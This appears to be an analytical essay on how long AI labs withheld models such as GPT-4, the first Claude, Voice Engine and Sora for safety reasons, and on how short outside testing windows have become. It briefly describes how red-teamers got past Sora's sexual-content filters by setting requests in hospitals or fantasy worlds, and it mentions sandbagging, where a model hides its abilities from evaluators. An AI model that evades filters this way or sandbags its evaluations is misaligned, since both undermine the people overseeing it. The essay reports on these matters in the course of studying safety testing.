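To estimate the risk of acceleration, OpenAI recruited forecasters who had done well in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the release's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect measurable signs of it. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. Six months after the actual release was mid-September 2023.

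OpenAI rejected the longer delay, and its system card gave no reason. It doubted that a quiet launch would help much because its recent releases had shown that low publicity may have little effect when a model gives ordinary people new abilities. The system card also described OpenAI's approach to this kind of forecasting as experimental. The forecasters predicted how waiting would affect competition but did not recommend it, and OpenAI still had to weigh that effect against what users would lose and what it could learn from releasing the model. Anthropic released its first Claude model in the same month, so a longer wait by OpenAI would not have kept every rival product off the market.

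A delay meant to slow a race helps because time passes, as with part of GPT-2's staged release, so more testers wouldn't shorten it. If OpenAI held GPT-4 back for this reason at any point before March, that delay would be weak evidence of how long a required test takes. OpenAI has not said how much of the wait, if any, was deliberate.

### The shortest and longest possible delay

OpenAI has never published the date on which GPT-4 would have come out without the safety work, but the evidence suggests several candidates.

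| If GPT-4 would otherwise have come out on | This would have to be true | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | Product work or a shortage of servers would have taken until March anyway | None |
| 7 February 2023 | OpenAI could have launched its own version when Microsoft opened Bing chat | 5 weeks |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI could have launched ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 15 weeks |
| Mid-September 2022 | OpenAI needed only a few weeks after pretraining to make GPT-4 usable | 6 months |
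| Early August 2022 | OpenAI could have sold the pretrained model as it was | Nearly 7½ months |

The August date is too early, because OpenAI would have had to launch a model that often didn't answer questions, before it had time to set up a service. That leaves a delay of anywhere from zero to about six months.

Safety concerns probably delayed GPT-4's release, but by less than six months. A six-month delay would mean that nothing OpenAI did after mid-September was needed to make GPT-4 a good enough product, which contradicts Lowe's account and the use of ChatGPT feedback. No delay would mean that every round of red-teaming and retraining fit inside time OpenAI needed for other work, and that its stated wish to avoid a race didn't affect the release date.

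The five-week figure has the most direct support, since Microsoft's customers were using a version of GPT-4 during those weeks. But it counts as a delay caused by safety work only if OpenAI had enough servers in February to launch its own service and spent the remaining weeks making the model safer. The 15-week figure depends on GPT-4 having been fit for public release in November, and nothing OpenAI has published shows that it was.

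In a post after GPT-4's launch, OpenAI wrote that it had spent "more than 6 months" making the model safer and more aligned after training ended. That can be true even if the model would have come out only a few weeks earlier without the safety work. Anyone who cites GPT-4 as proof that safety testing takes six months is therefore treating the longest plausible delay as if OpenAI had measured it.

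## Why did Anthropic keep its first Claude private in 2022?

Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude for between seven months and a year before releasing Claude in March 2023. Its leaders have mostly attributed the wait to a fear of starting a race between AI companies, and they stopped waiting after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. OpenAI also worried about a race while preparing GPT-4, but it was retraining and testing that model at the same time. Anthropic has described much less testing of the first Claude, so this delay is weak evidence of how long a safety test takes.

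Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in late 2020 with several colleagues to found Anthropic, and they promised to put safety first.

### When the wait began and ended

Accounts differ on when the first Claude existed. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022. Ben Mann, one of the company's founders, reportedly dated a working chatbot to March of that year. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic engineer, said in 2023 that the company had built something as capable as ChatGPT by May 2022. TIME reported that training ended that summer.

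| Account | When the first Claude existed | Time until ChatGPT (30 November 2022) | Time until Claude's release (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mann | March 2022 | 8 to 9 months | 12 months |
| Anthropic | Spring 2022 | 6 to 9 months | 10 to 12 months |
| Hatfield-Dodds | May 2022 | 6 to 7 months | 10 months |
| TIME | Summer 2022 | 3 to 6 months | 7 to 9 months |

These people may all be right, because they may be describing different stages. Anthropic could have had a chatbot that its staff could talk to in March, a much better one in May, and a version it considered finished in August. The model that customers got in 2023 may have been newer than any of these, in which case the gap between its training and its release was shorter than the table suggests.

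The end date of the hold is also slightly unclear. NDTV gives March 2023 as the launch of Claude 1, but Anthropic wrote on 8 March that it had already begun deploying the model. At first, only customers Anthropic had approved could use Claude. The general public got access with Claude 2, which came out on 11 July 2023.

In early 2025, Amodei gave a shorter figure in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, saying the company had delayed the release by roughly six months. He didn't say which months he meant. The delay could have run from about September 2022 to March 2023, or from May 2022 until ChatGPT appeared and largely removed Anthropic's reason for waiting.

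### What Anthropic wrote in 2023

*Core views on AI safety* is Anthropic's statement closest in time to the events, though it was published three months after ChatGPT's release. In two sentences about keeping Claude private, Anthropic wrote that the company had decided to "prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments", and had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

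Anthropic put those sentences in a paragraph about capabilities research, meaning work to make AI better at tasks in general. It said that it mostly did not publish this work, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do. Elsewhere in the post, it warned that competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy AI systems they couldn't trust. A reader could infer from this that Anthropic held Claude back to avoid a race, but the company did not say so outright. In the passage on Claude, it also did not mention any test the model had failed or any safeguard it still needed.

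Later in 2023, several employees said more directly that Anthropic had seriously considered releasing Claude publicly in the spring of 2022 but decided against it for fear of feeding an arms race. Tom Brown, a co-founder, said that Claude's potential to be a really big deal was the argument both for and against releasing it. Hatfield-Dodds said more broadly that the staff didn't feel they could release it safely.

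### Three reasons, and what could have satisfied them

Testing Claude could not have removed the fear of a race, because a race depends on what other companies do. Even if a year of tests had found nothing wrong, Anthropic would have had the same reason to keep the model private. A good result might even have made the problem worse, since an impressive and well-behaved chatbot would have given competitors more reason to hurry.

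Amodei's second reason was time. In a February 2026 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said the company had worried that an arms race would "not give us enough time to build these systems safely". He seems to have meant time for developers generally to learn how to make such systems safe, including later, more powerful ones, which is a much larger job than checking one chatbot. At the Council on Foreign Relations he said, more narrowly, that the technology was so new that Anthropic wasn't sure of the model's safety properties. Tests could in principle have reduced that uncertainty, but he didn't describe any that the company ran for this purpose, or say what result would have been good enough.

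The third reason was research. Anthropic argued in 2023 that much safety research needs large models, because some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some methods don't work on small models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles. Anthropic also wanted to know how such methods would change as models grew, so it needed a large model of its own to study.

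But a company can study a model while the public uses it. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT and used what it learned to refine GPT-4. Research explains Anthropic's wait only if a launch would have diverted engineers or chips from the research, or if the work was risky to do on a public product. The word "prioritize" suggests the first reason, which is plausible for a small company, but Anthropic did not say how much research a launch would have displaced. Research also has no natural end date, so it doesn't readily explain why Anthropic stopped waiting when it did.

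In March 2023 Anthropic was still planning to commit publicly to safety standards it would have to meet before developing more capable models, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models. So when it held back the first Claude in 2022, it had no published standard for the model to meet.

### ChatGPT ended it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Amodei said in a 2026 interview that Anthropic had waited until another company released such a model, then concluded that the arms race had started and that it could release its own. This agrees with what Anthropic wrote in 2023 about the narrowing gap between Claude and the models already available to the public. Holding Claude back could also no longer prevent a race.

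OpenAI's launch date largely determined how long Anthropic waited. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, OpenAI officials at one point considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. If they had, Anthropic might have held Claude back for another three and a half months, even though the model and its test results would have been the same.

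Fear of starting a race doesn't explain the three and a half months between ChatGPT's launch and Claude's, when Anthropic presumably had ordinary product work to do, and perhaps more safety work. That interval can be used to make a rough estimate of the delay. If Anthropic had decided in late May 2022 to release Claude and had needed the same time to prepare, Claude would have come out in mid-September, about six months earlier than it did, which matches Amodei's figure. If training ended only in late August, the same calculation gives a delay of three months. The delay would be a year if the chatbot of March 2022 could have gone straight to customers, but that is hard to believe of a company that had never launched a product.

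Money may also have affected the timing. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had put $500 million into Anthropic, went bankrupt in November 2022, the same month ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic could no longer expect more money from one of its largest backers, and a product would have helped it attract others. The only evidence that money affected the timing is the sequence of events, and Anthropic has not given it as a reason.

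### What the wait cost Anthropic

Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" in the February 2026 interview. He said it had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI and had probably gained the world a few months.

Both times Amodei told the story, he was answering a challenge to his company's sincerity. At the Council on Foreign Relations, the moderator had said that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing. In 2026, the interviewer, Nikhil Kamath, had told him that people distrust anyone in business who claims to be doing good, and Amodei replied that they should judge Anthropic by its actions. An example of a costly sacrifice was useful to him in both conversations. He may well be right about the cost, but he was recalling the event more than two years later in the first conversation and more than three in the second, and he had an interest in how it looked.

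Later events partly support him. ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application in history, and Anthropic took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah. Before Claude 2 opened to the public, Claude had hundreds of thousands of users while ChatGPT had more than 100 million. But some of that gap arose after the hold ended. Anthropic still restricted Claude to approved customers for about four months after the March launch, when it could no longer have been worried about being first. It also focused on business customers for years, which is another reason its share of the consumer market was small.

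People had no widely available chatbot of this kind until ChatGPT came out, so if Claude was as good as Hatfield-Dodds said, keeping it private left them without one for several months. ChatGPT's release mostly ended the public's loss, which is the one that matters for the invisible graveyard argument.

### Was there a product to release?

Anthropic may not have been able to create the "ChatGPT moment" that it is said to have given up. Fortune reports Amodei as saying that when he and his colleagues started the company, they had no idea how or when it would make money. Anthropic may have had a good model but not the app, servers or staff to support millions of people. ChatGPT was also free to try, and Anthropic would have had to pay for the computing needed to match that offer.

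On the other hand, employees remember a real debate about releasing Claude in the spring of 2022, which suggests that some people thought a release was possible. OpenAI turned its existing projects into a public product in about two weeks once Altman demanded it, although it was a bigger company that already sold access to its models. A modest launch for approved customers, like the one Anthropic eventually chose, would have needed far less than ChatGPT did.

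Nobody outside Anthropic has published a comparison of the 2022 version of Claude with the first ChatGPT, so the claim that the two were equally capable relies on statements by the company's staff.

### Did the private Claude speed up ChatGPT?

Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI heard rumours in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT came out two weeks later. If the sources are right, Anthropic helped set off the race by building Claude, even without releasing it.

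This weakens Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months, but does not refute it. The race still started more than two months later than it would have if Anthropic had launched Claude in September. It may have started three and a half months sooner than if nobody outside Anthropic had heard about Claude, since OpenAI had been considering a March launch. This second comparison is less certain because OpenAI had only considered the March date, its staff were already building a "super-assistant", and one of its founders was separately working on a chat interface. OpenAI might have launched in December or January without any rumour.

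Defenders of Anthropic reply that OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT, which is a fair answer to the question of blame. But keeping a model from the public was not enough to delay a race, because competitors could react to what they heard about it.

Secrecy also limited how well the delay could reassure competitors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes "costly signals" as statements or actions that would harm the sender if it backed down or broke its word. In a study of how companies release language models, its researchers treated the Claude delay as a costly signal that Anthropic was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. But a competitor has to know about a signal to be reassured by it. In November 2022 OpenAI had apparently heard that Anthropic had a chatbot project. It is unclear whether OpenAI had also heard that Anthropic had chosen not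 to release the chatbot, and Altman acted as if a launch might be close.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

Some people understood the hold as part of a standing policy to build models as good as anyone's for research but release them only after a competitor had released something as good. The writer Gwern Branwen later recalled getting this impression from a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. His recollection is some of the best evidence that Anthropic was already concerned about a race at the time, though he too wrote it down later.

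The question became a dispute in 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and described it as ahead of competing models. In a forum discussion, *Anthropic AI made the right call*, one participant summarized the critics' claims. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had said that Amodei gave him a commitment not to "meaningfully advance the frontier", and senior staff had privately given others a similar impression, although nobody could produce quotes. The participant did not think Anthropic had broken its deployment commitments. Some employees have said that staying behind was a strategy at the time and never a promise.

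Anthropic's public writing supports the employees. In 2023 the company said it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave safety researchers working on models far behind the best ones. It called this a balancing act and did not promise to wait for competitors. These statements don't show what Amodei told people in private, and an investor who heard a firm assurance has reason to feel misled even if Anthropic never published it.

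In 2026 Amodei called the situation in 2022 a "one-time overhang", meaning that Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were before the public could, until ChatGPT came out. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, its stated reason was what the model could do, which a test can measure.

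## Why were voice-cloning and video models kept from the public for so long?

In late 2022, OpenAI built Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. Almost four years later, it still lets only approved customers clone a voice, a longer hold than those on GPT-2, GPT-4 and Claude. Testing explains little of the wait. OpenAI could build some of the safeguards it wanted itself, but it also urged banks, governments and the public to prepare for cloned voices, and it couldn't control when they would. OpenAI took about ten months to release its video generator, Sora, after first showing it, partly because of the cost of running the model.

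### The parts of Voice Engine that came out

Voice Engine reads text aloud by predicting how a person would sound saying it, based on a sample of their speech. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) that the model needs no extra training for each speaker. A user can therefore clone many voices almost as easily as one.

OpenAI released the less risky uses first. In September 2023 it used Voice Engine to let ChatGPT speak, and in November it offered developers six preset voices for their own apps. Professional actors had recorded the samples for these voices. OpenAI had started choosing actors for ChatGPT in May, so even the ChatGPT voices involved about four months of casting and recording.

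The public could hear Voice Engine within a year of its creation. OpenAI held back only the option to clone someone else's voice from a sample. The training-to-release gap doesn't measure that hold, which continued after the gap ended with the launch of ChatGPT's voice feature.

OpenAI had been testing its voice-cloning tool privately with a few partners since late 2023. In March 2024, it told reporters that up to 100 developers would get the tool through an application process, but it then decided against the wider release. According to The Japan Times (2024), only about 10 developers had the tool by the end of the month, and a spokesperson said OpenAI had scaled back the plan after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and people in creative work. The spokesperson did not say that the model had failed a test.

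On 29 March OpenAI announced the small preview and said it would not release voice cloning widely for now. Ten days earlier it had applied to trademark the name Voice Engine, which suggests it still expected to sell the technology, as the Associated Press noted in *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024).

OpenAI kept this restriction in later models. GPT-4o, introduced in 2024, could produce speech directly, but OpenAI limited its general release to preset voices. In March 2025 the company launched another speech model with the same limit, and wrote in *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025) that it was exploring ways for developers to bring their own voices. By then GPT-4o's abilities seemed to have replaced Voice Engine, according to The Decoder. Cloning was still open only to a few partners that May, BGR reported in *ChatGPT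 delayed a feature that people shouldn't be allowed to use anyway* (2025).

OpenAI announced "broader access to Custom Voices" in Salama's *Updates for developers building with voice* (2025) on 22 December 2025, almost 21 months after the preview. Customers still had to be eligible and apply through OpenAI's sales team, and both requirements remained in October 2026. OpenAI now asks for two recordings of the same person. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence stating that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI's use of it, and the request fails if they change any of the wording. The second is the sample to copy. An organisation can create at most 20 voices this way.

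Any developer who pays for OpenAI's services can also create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent. This needs no consent recording, because the user supplies no one's voice. OpenAI tells users not to ask for an imitation of a named person.

### Waiting for the banks

*Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the preview, describes the safeguards already in place. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio so that it could trace a recording back to the model, and it monitored how partners used the model.

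These rules are easier to enforce with 10 partners under contract than with millions of users. OpenAI thought any wide release of voice cloning, its own or anyone else's, needed two more safeguards, the first two in this table. It also encouraged four changes in the wider world.

| What OpenAI wanted | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|
| A check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice | OpenAI |
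| A "no-go" list that blocks voices too similar to those of prominent people | OpenAI |
| An end to voice login for bank accounts and other sensitive information | Banks and other companies that use it |
| Policies to protect people's voices | Mainly governments |
| A public that understands what AI can do, including deceive | Schools, the press, governments and AI companies |
| Better ways of tracing where audio and video came from | AI companies, and the websites that would have to use them |

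OpenAI wrote that its conversations and small tests would inform a decision about "whether and how" to release cloning, and it did not promise a release once the outside changes were complete. But it presented those changes as preparation for a technology that was coming anyway, and it had a reason to wait as long as they were incomplete.

As with GPT-2's staged release, hiring more people would speed up only part of the work. Suppose OpenAI needs three months for the speaker check and one month for the list of barred voices, and banks need two to ten years to stop using voice login. If OpenAI waited for all three, it would release voice cloning in two to ten years, even if it finished the speaker check in a week.

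OpenAI also didn't say what would count as completing most of these changes. For example, it didn't say how many banks had to drop voice login, in which countries, or how well the public had to understand fake audio. The public may never finish learning about fake audio, since people who learn to notice the flaws in one generation of cloned voices will have to learn again when the next generation doesn't have those flaws.

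Some outside changes do happen quickly. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in early 2024, thousands of voters in the state received automated calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice. The US Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in such calls illegal in February, as Slator noted in *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. The commission already had power over automated calls, so it could act alone. But no single body can end voice login everywhere, and the ban doesn't stop callers who are willing to break the law.

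When OpenAI widened access in 2025, Salama didn't report that any of the four outside changes had happened. The post described better audio models and explained that access was limited to eligible customers to ensure safe use. OpenAI therefore seems to have ended part of the hold by choosing its customers and checking consent, which it could have done earlier. OpenAI's instructions to developers don't mention a list of barred voices, though the company may use one without telling them.

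The consent check has a weakness that OpenAI can't remove by itself. A fraudster could use another company's tool to fake a recording of the victim reading the consent sentence, then submit it with a real sample of the victim's voice. Whether this works depends on how well OpenAI can recognise artificial speech and how easily the fraudster can clone the voice elsewhere.

### ElevenLabs did not wait

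The start-up ElevenLabs opened a test version of its voice-cloning service in January 2023, about 14 months before OpenAI announced its preview. Users uploaded a few minutes of someone's speech and typed what they wanted the voice to say. ElevenLabs said it had built the technology for dubbing films, audiobooks and games into other languages, according to Fortune (2023).

People misused the voice-cloning tool almost immediately. Vice found that members of 4chan, an anonymous message board, appeared to have used it to imitate celebrities such as Joe Rogan and Emma Watson saying racist and other offensive things. Fortune described a fake Watson reading from *Mein Kampf* and a fake Bill Gates claiming that a Covid-19 vaccine causes AIDS.

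Within days, ElevenLabs said it would stop free users from creating custom voices, ban accounts reported for harmful content and launch a tool to detect AI-generated audio (Tech Newsday, *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*, 2023). It could have had at least the first of these safeguards in place at launch. A tester told to spend an afternoon misusing the service would very likely have tried to imitate a celebrity.

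The episode is good evidence of what happens when a company releases voice cloning with few checks, but weaker evidence of what would have happened with OpenAI's tool, since OpenAI planned to approve each developer. The first clips were also mostly crude provocations, and fraud is harder to see because criminals don't post the recordings they use. The security company Recorded Future reported that criminals were already abusing voice cloning, and that cloned voices could get past voice login and make scams more convincing. It named ElevenLabs as one of the most popular cloning services.

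The misuse slowed ElevenLabs only briefly. Investors valued it at $1.1 billion in January 2024, according to Entrepreneur, two months before OpenAI cut the number of developers it planned to give access to its own voice-cloning model from 100 to about 10. Papercup, Deepdub and Respeecher were also building businesses on artificial voices. OpenAI was withholding technology that people could already buy, much as it had kept back the full GPT-2 after the Brown students published their copy.

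Two larger companies also announced voice-cloning models and then kept them private. Microsoft presented VALL-E in January 2023 and said it could imitate a speaker from a three-second sample. Its researchers warned that people might use the model to impersonate someone or to fool systems that identify speakers by voice. In June, Meta presented Voicebox, which needed only two seconds of audio, and said it was withholding the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. Neither company set a release date or named a test its model would have to pass.

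VALL-E and Voicebox were research projects, and the companies might not have turned them into products even if no one had worried about misuse. Microsoft also sells a different voice-cloning service to customers who provide a recording of the speaker consenting to a synthetic version of their voice. Its decision to withhold VALL-E is therefore weak evidence of how long it would take to make cloning safe enough to sell.

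### Sora's ten months

OpenAI showed Sora, which makes short videos from written descriptions, in February 2024 and released it on 9 December. The company's explanation for the wait changed during the year.

In March 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that much work remained before Sora would be as easy to run as DALL-E, the company's image generator. Fortune (2024) described the cost of running Sora as prohibitively high. OpenAI also acknowledged that the risk of misinformation in an election year would affect its launch plans. Sora came out in December, five weeks after the US presidential election. OpenAI may have waited for the election to pass, or testing may have taken until December, but the date alone doesn't show which mattered.

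Early in 2024, OpenAI had testers try a version of Sora without the safeguards planned for the product. From September into December, outside testers in nine countries used successive versions of the product and examined more than 15,000 videos. According to the *Sora System Card* (2024), they found that a request set in a hospital or a fantasy world could get around the filters against sexual content until OpenAI added further protections. They also took the most worrying video they had made and pushed it further with Sora's editing tools, which gave them material that no single request would have produced.

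In response to the tests, OpenAI adjusted its filters, blocked more words, and applied stricter rules to uploaded pictures that showed people. In its own evaluation, it tried about 200 requests for sexual material that broke its rules, and the filters stopped 97.6% of them. A separate program for recognising children correctly identified 1,555 of 1,589 realistic images. OpenAI rejected uploads that showed real children, but it could miss some of these images, so it also used human reviewers and filtered the finished videos.

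More than 300 artists and other early users tried Sora during the same months and sent it over 500,000 requests. Their work mostly improved the product. For example, they told OpenAI that a visible watermark got in the way of professional use, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without one but kept a hidden record of each video's origin. OpenAI also used their requests to build its safety evaluations.

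OpenAI had not solved the problem of impersonation by December, so it launched Sora without the riskiest feature for most users, as it had done with Voice Engine's preset voices. Only a small group of invited testers could make videos of people while OpenAI worked on its concerns about deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). The fear of impersonation therefore delayed this feature for longer than it delayed Sora itself.

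Safety work probably delayed Sora by less than ten months, because Murati's description of the cost makes a full public launch in February 2024 hard to imagine. A delay of about three months is more plausible, if the product that testers received in September was otherwise nearly ready and OpenAI had enough chips to run it. But OpenAI wrote that the versions it gave testers differed in maturity, so its engineers were still building the product during the tests. If they would have needed until December anyway, safety work caused no delay. OpenAI hasn't published enough to choose between these two estimates.

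OpenAI also closed Sora because of computing power. It had released a better version, Sora 2, with its own app on 30 September 2025. By March 2026, users could upload pictures of people if they declared that those people had consented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. This is a much weaker check than the spoken consent OpenAI requires for cloned voices, because a dishonest user can simply make a false declaration. OpenAI described the rule on 23 March and announced the next day that it was closing Sora.

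An OpenAI spokesperson linked Sora's closure to growing demand for computing power in a statement to Engadget, published in *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The research team would continue working on simulations for robotics. Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) that Sora had been using a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. The app had also raised alarms in Hollywood, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), but OpenAI didn't give that as its reason.

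OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and scheduled the developer version to end on 24 September, according to *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The public had been able to use Sora for less than 17 months. The closure makes it more plausible that a shortage of computing power had also delayed the launch, although running an app for a large audience in 2026 was a different problem from launching one in 2024.

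### Who lost by waiting?

OpenAI named several organisations that were trying Voice Engine, and their uses suggest some of what others were missing. Dimagi, which makes software for community health workers, used it to give the workers spoken feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, an informal mixed language popular in Kenya. HeyGen translated videos while keeping the original speaker's voice. Livox offered more natural voices to people with disabilities who can't speak.

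A young patient at Lifespan, a non-profit health system that works with Brown University's medical school, had lost her fluent speech because of a brain tumour. Her doctors used Voice Engine to recreate her voice from the soundtrack of a video she had recorded for a school project.

These people had access, so the hold didn't harm them, but it did harm others with similar needs whose hospital or employer was not an OpenAI partner. Many of them had substitutes. From November 2023, someone who only needed an app to read aloud could use OpenAI's preset voices, and someone who wanted their own voice back could try ElevenLabs or one of its competitors. The loss was greatest for patients with very little recorded speech, because ElevenLabs asked for a few minutes of audio in early 2023 and a family may have only a few seconds of clear sound from an old video.

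Fraudsters had the same substitutes, which also limits the harm that the hold could prevent. A tool that needs only fifteen seconds of speech is useful to them too, because most people have posted at least that much online or left it on someone's voicemail. But Voice Engine would have come with consent rules, monitoring and a watermark, so a criminal with enough audio for another service had good reason to use that service instead. The hold can have prevented only the fraud that needed Voice Engine and would have got past its safeguards, and nobody has measured how much that was.

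The case for waiting is stronger if the alternative was to put cloning into ChatGPT. BGR's writer, who supported the hold, argued that many people who would never seek out a specialist service would try cloning a friend's voice if ChatGPT offered it. He pointed to the fake images users made once ChatGPT had a better image generator. A surge of cloned clips could do a lot of harm even if each was only a prank, and ElevenLabs' presence in the market wouldn't have prevented it.

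In March 2024 OpenAI was deciding whether to give its voice-cloning tool to 10 approved developers or up to 100. The larger group would still have had to apply, and OpenAI could have imposed the same contracts and monitoring on them. Choosing the smaller group probably prevented little fraud, since criminals could use other tools, and it denied access to as many as 90 developers, perhaps including some who worked with patients.

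The check that OpenAI eventually adopted shuts out patients who have already lost their speech, because a person must read the consent sentence aloud before OpenAI will copy their voice. People with a degenerative disease can record the sentence while they can still speak. The patient at Lifespan could not have passed the check with a school video, and OpenAI's instructions describe no exception for medical use.

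## Did safety testing get shorter after GPT-4?

Press reports in 2024 and 2025 described OpenAI cutting its safety tests from months to a week or less. Outside testers often did have only about a week with later models, and some didn't finish their work. But the usual comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the change, because OpenAI spent much of that model's six-month testing period retraining it.

### One week for GPT-4o

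OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had rushed through the framework's evaluations in a week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. According to the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun. Many employees were dismayed, although they expected the model to pass.

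A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that one week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the schedule was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for a few weeks so that it could start as soon as it had the model. It had also booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Doing this work before the model was ready shortened the wait.

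The team had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders in April that if the tests turned up something alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result could therefore have changed which version the public got without changing the launch date. But the plan depended on people understanding the results in time, and the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, a board that reviews test results for OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them.

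The single week of GPT-4o testing covered only the Preparedness evaluations. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes OpenAI's statement that red-teamers had used successive versions of the model since early March, about two and a half months before the launch.

The preparedness team member said of the experience, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. She also said it would allow more time in future.

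### From months to days

In April 2025, days before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that a current tester called the change "reckless".

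OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

The time testers needed to find something serious is a better comparison for the few days than GPT-4's six months, which City AM used. Testers found some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), which retells the Financial Times report. Testers with one week might well have missed them. But testers of later models already knew about those capabilities and could check for them on the first day.

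### How long outside testers had

Developers publish more about outside testers' access to their models than about their own testing schedules. These testers include METR, a non-profit that measures how well models can work without human help; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests for biological risks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments.

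Most of the figures below come from the blogger miclchen's list, which quotes the developers' own documents. Miclchen compiled the list with an AI model, checked only some of the entries and advises readers to consult the originals.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time with the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2½ months before launch | miclchen |
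| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside evaluators | 1 week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Microsoft | "Several weeks" | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
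| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |

These periods didn't get steadily shorter. METR had about twice as long with o3 as with GPT-4.5. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI also chose "more than two weeks" as the longest continuous outside access to o3. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that OpenAI gave testers a lot more access to GPT-5 than usual. The clearest reduction was at Anthropic, where the UK institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with its successor less than three months later.

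The table has no comparable figure for GPT-4, because OpenAI said when it began recruiting outside experts but not how long each of them had the model. It also leaves out every test whose length nobody published. In the same survey, xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing the model in question. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, chose "more than three weeks", but said only that it intended to share its model with testers.

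Less is public about the testing of models from late 2026. A British government spokesperson said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release that September, but didn't say for how long. The spokesperson was responding to a report that Anthropic had left AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without giving AISI early access. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI had published findings on the first Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it, but that doesn't show how long the tests took.

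### What the testers left undone

Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time.

METR tested earlier versions of o3. According to OpenAI's summary, METR said that outsiders can give only limited assurances about a model's safety if they test it only after training is complete. It wanted tests during development and tests for sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. METR saw no deliberate sandbagging in o3's answers, but said that it might not have been visible there. To solve this problem, METR would have needed to see more of the model's reasoning, rather than spend more days on the same answers.

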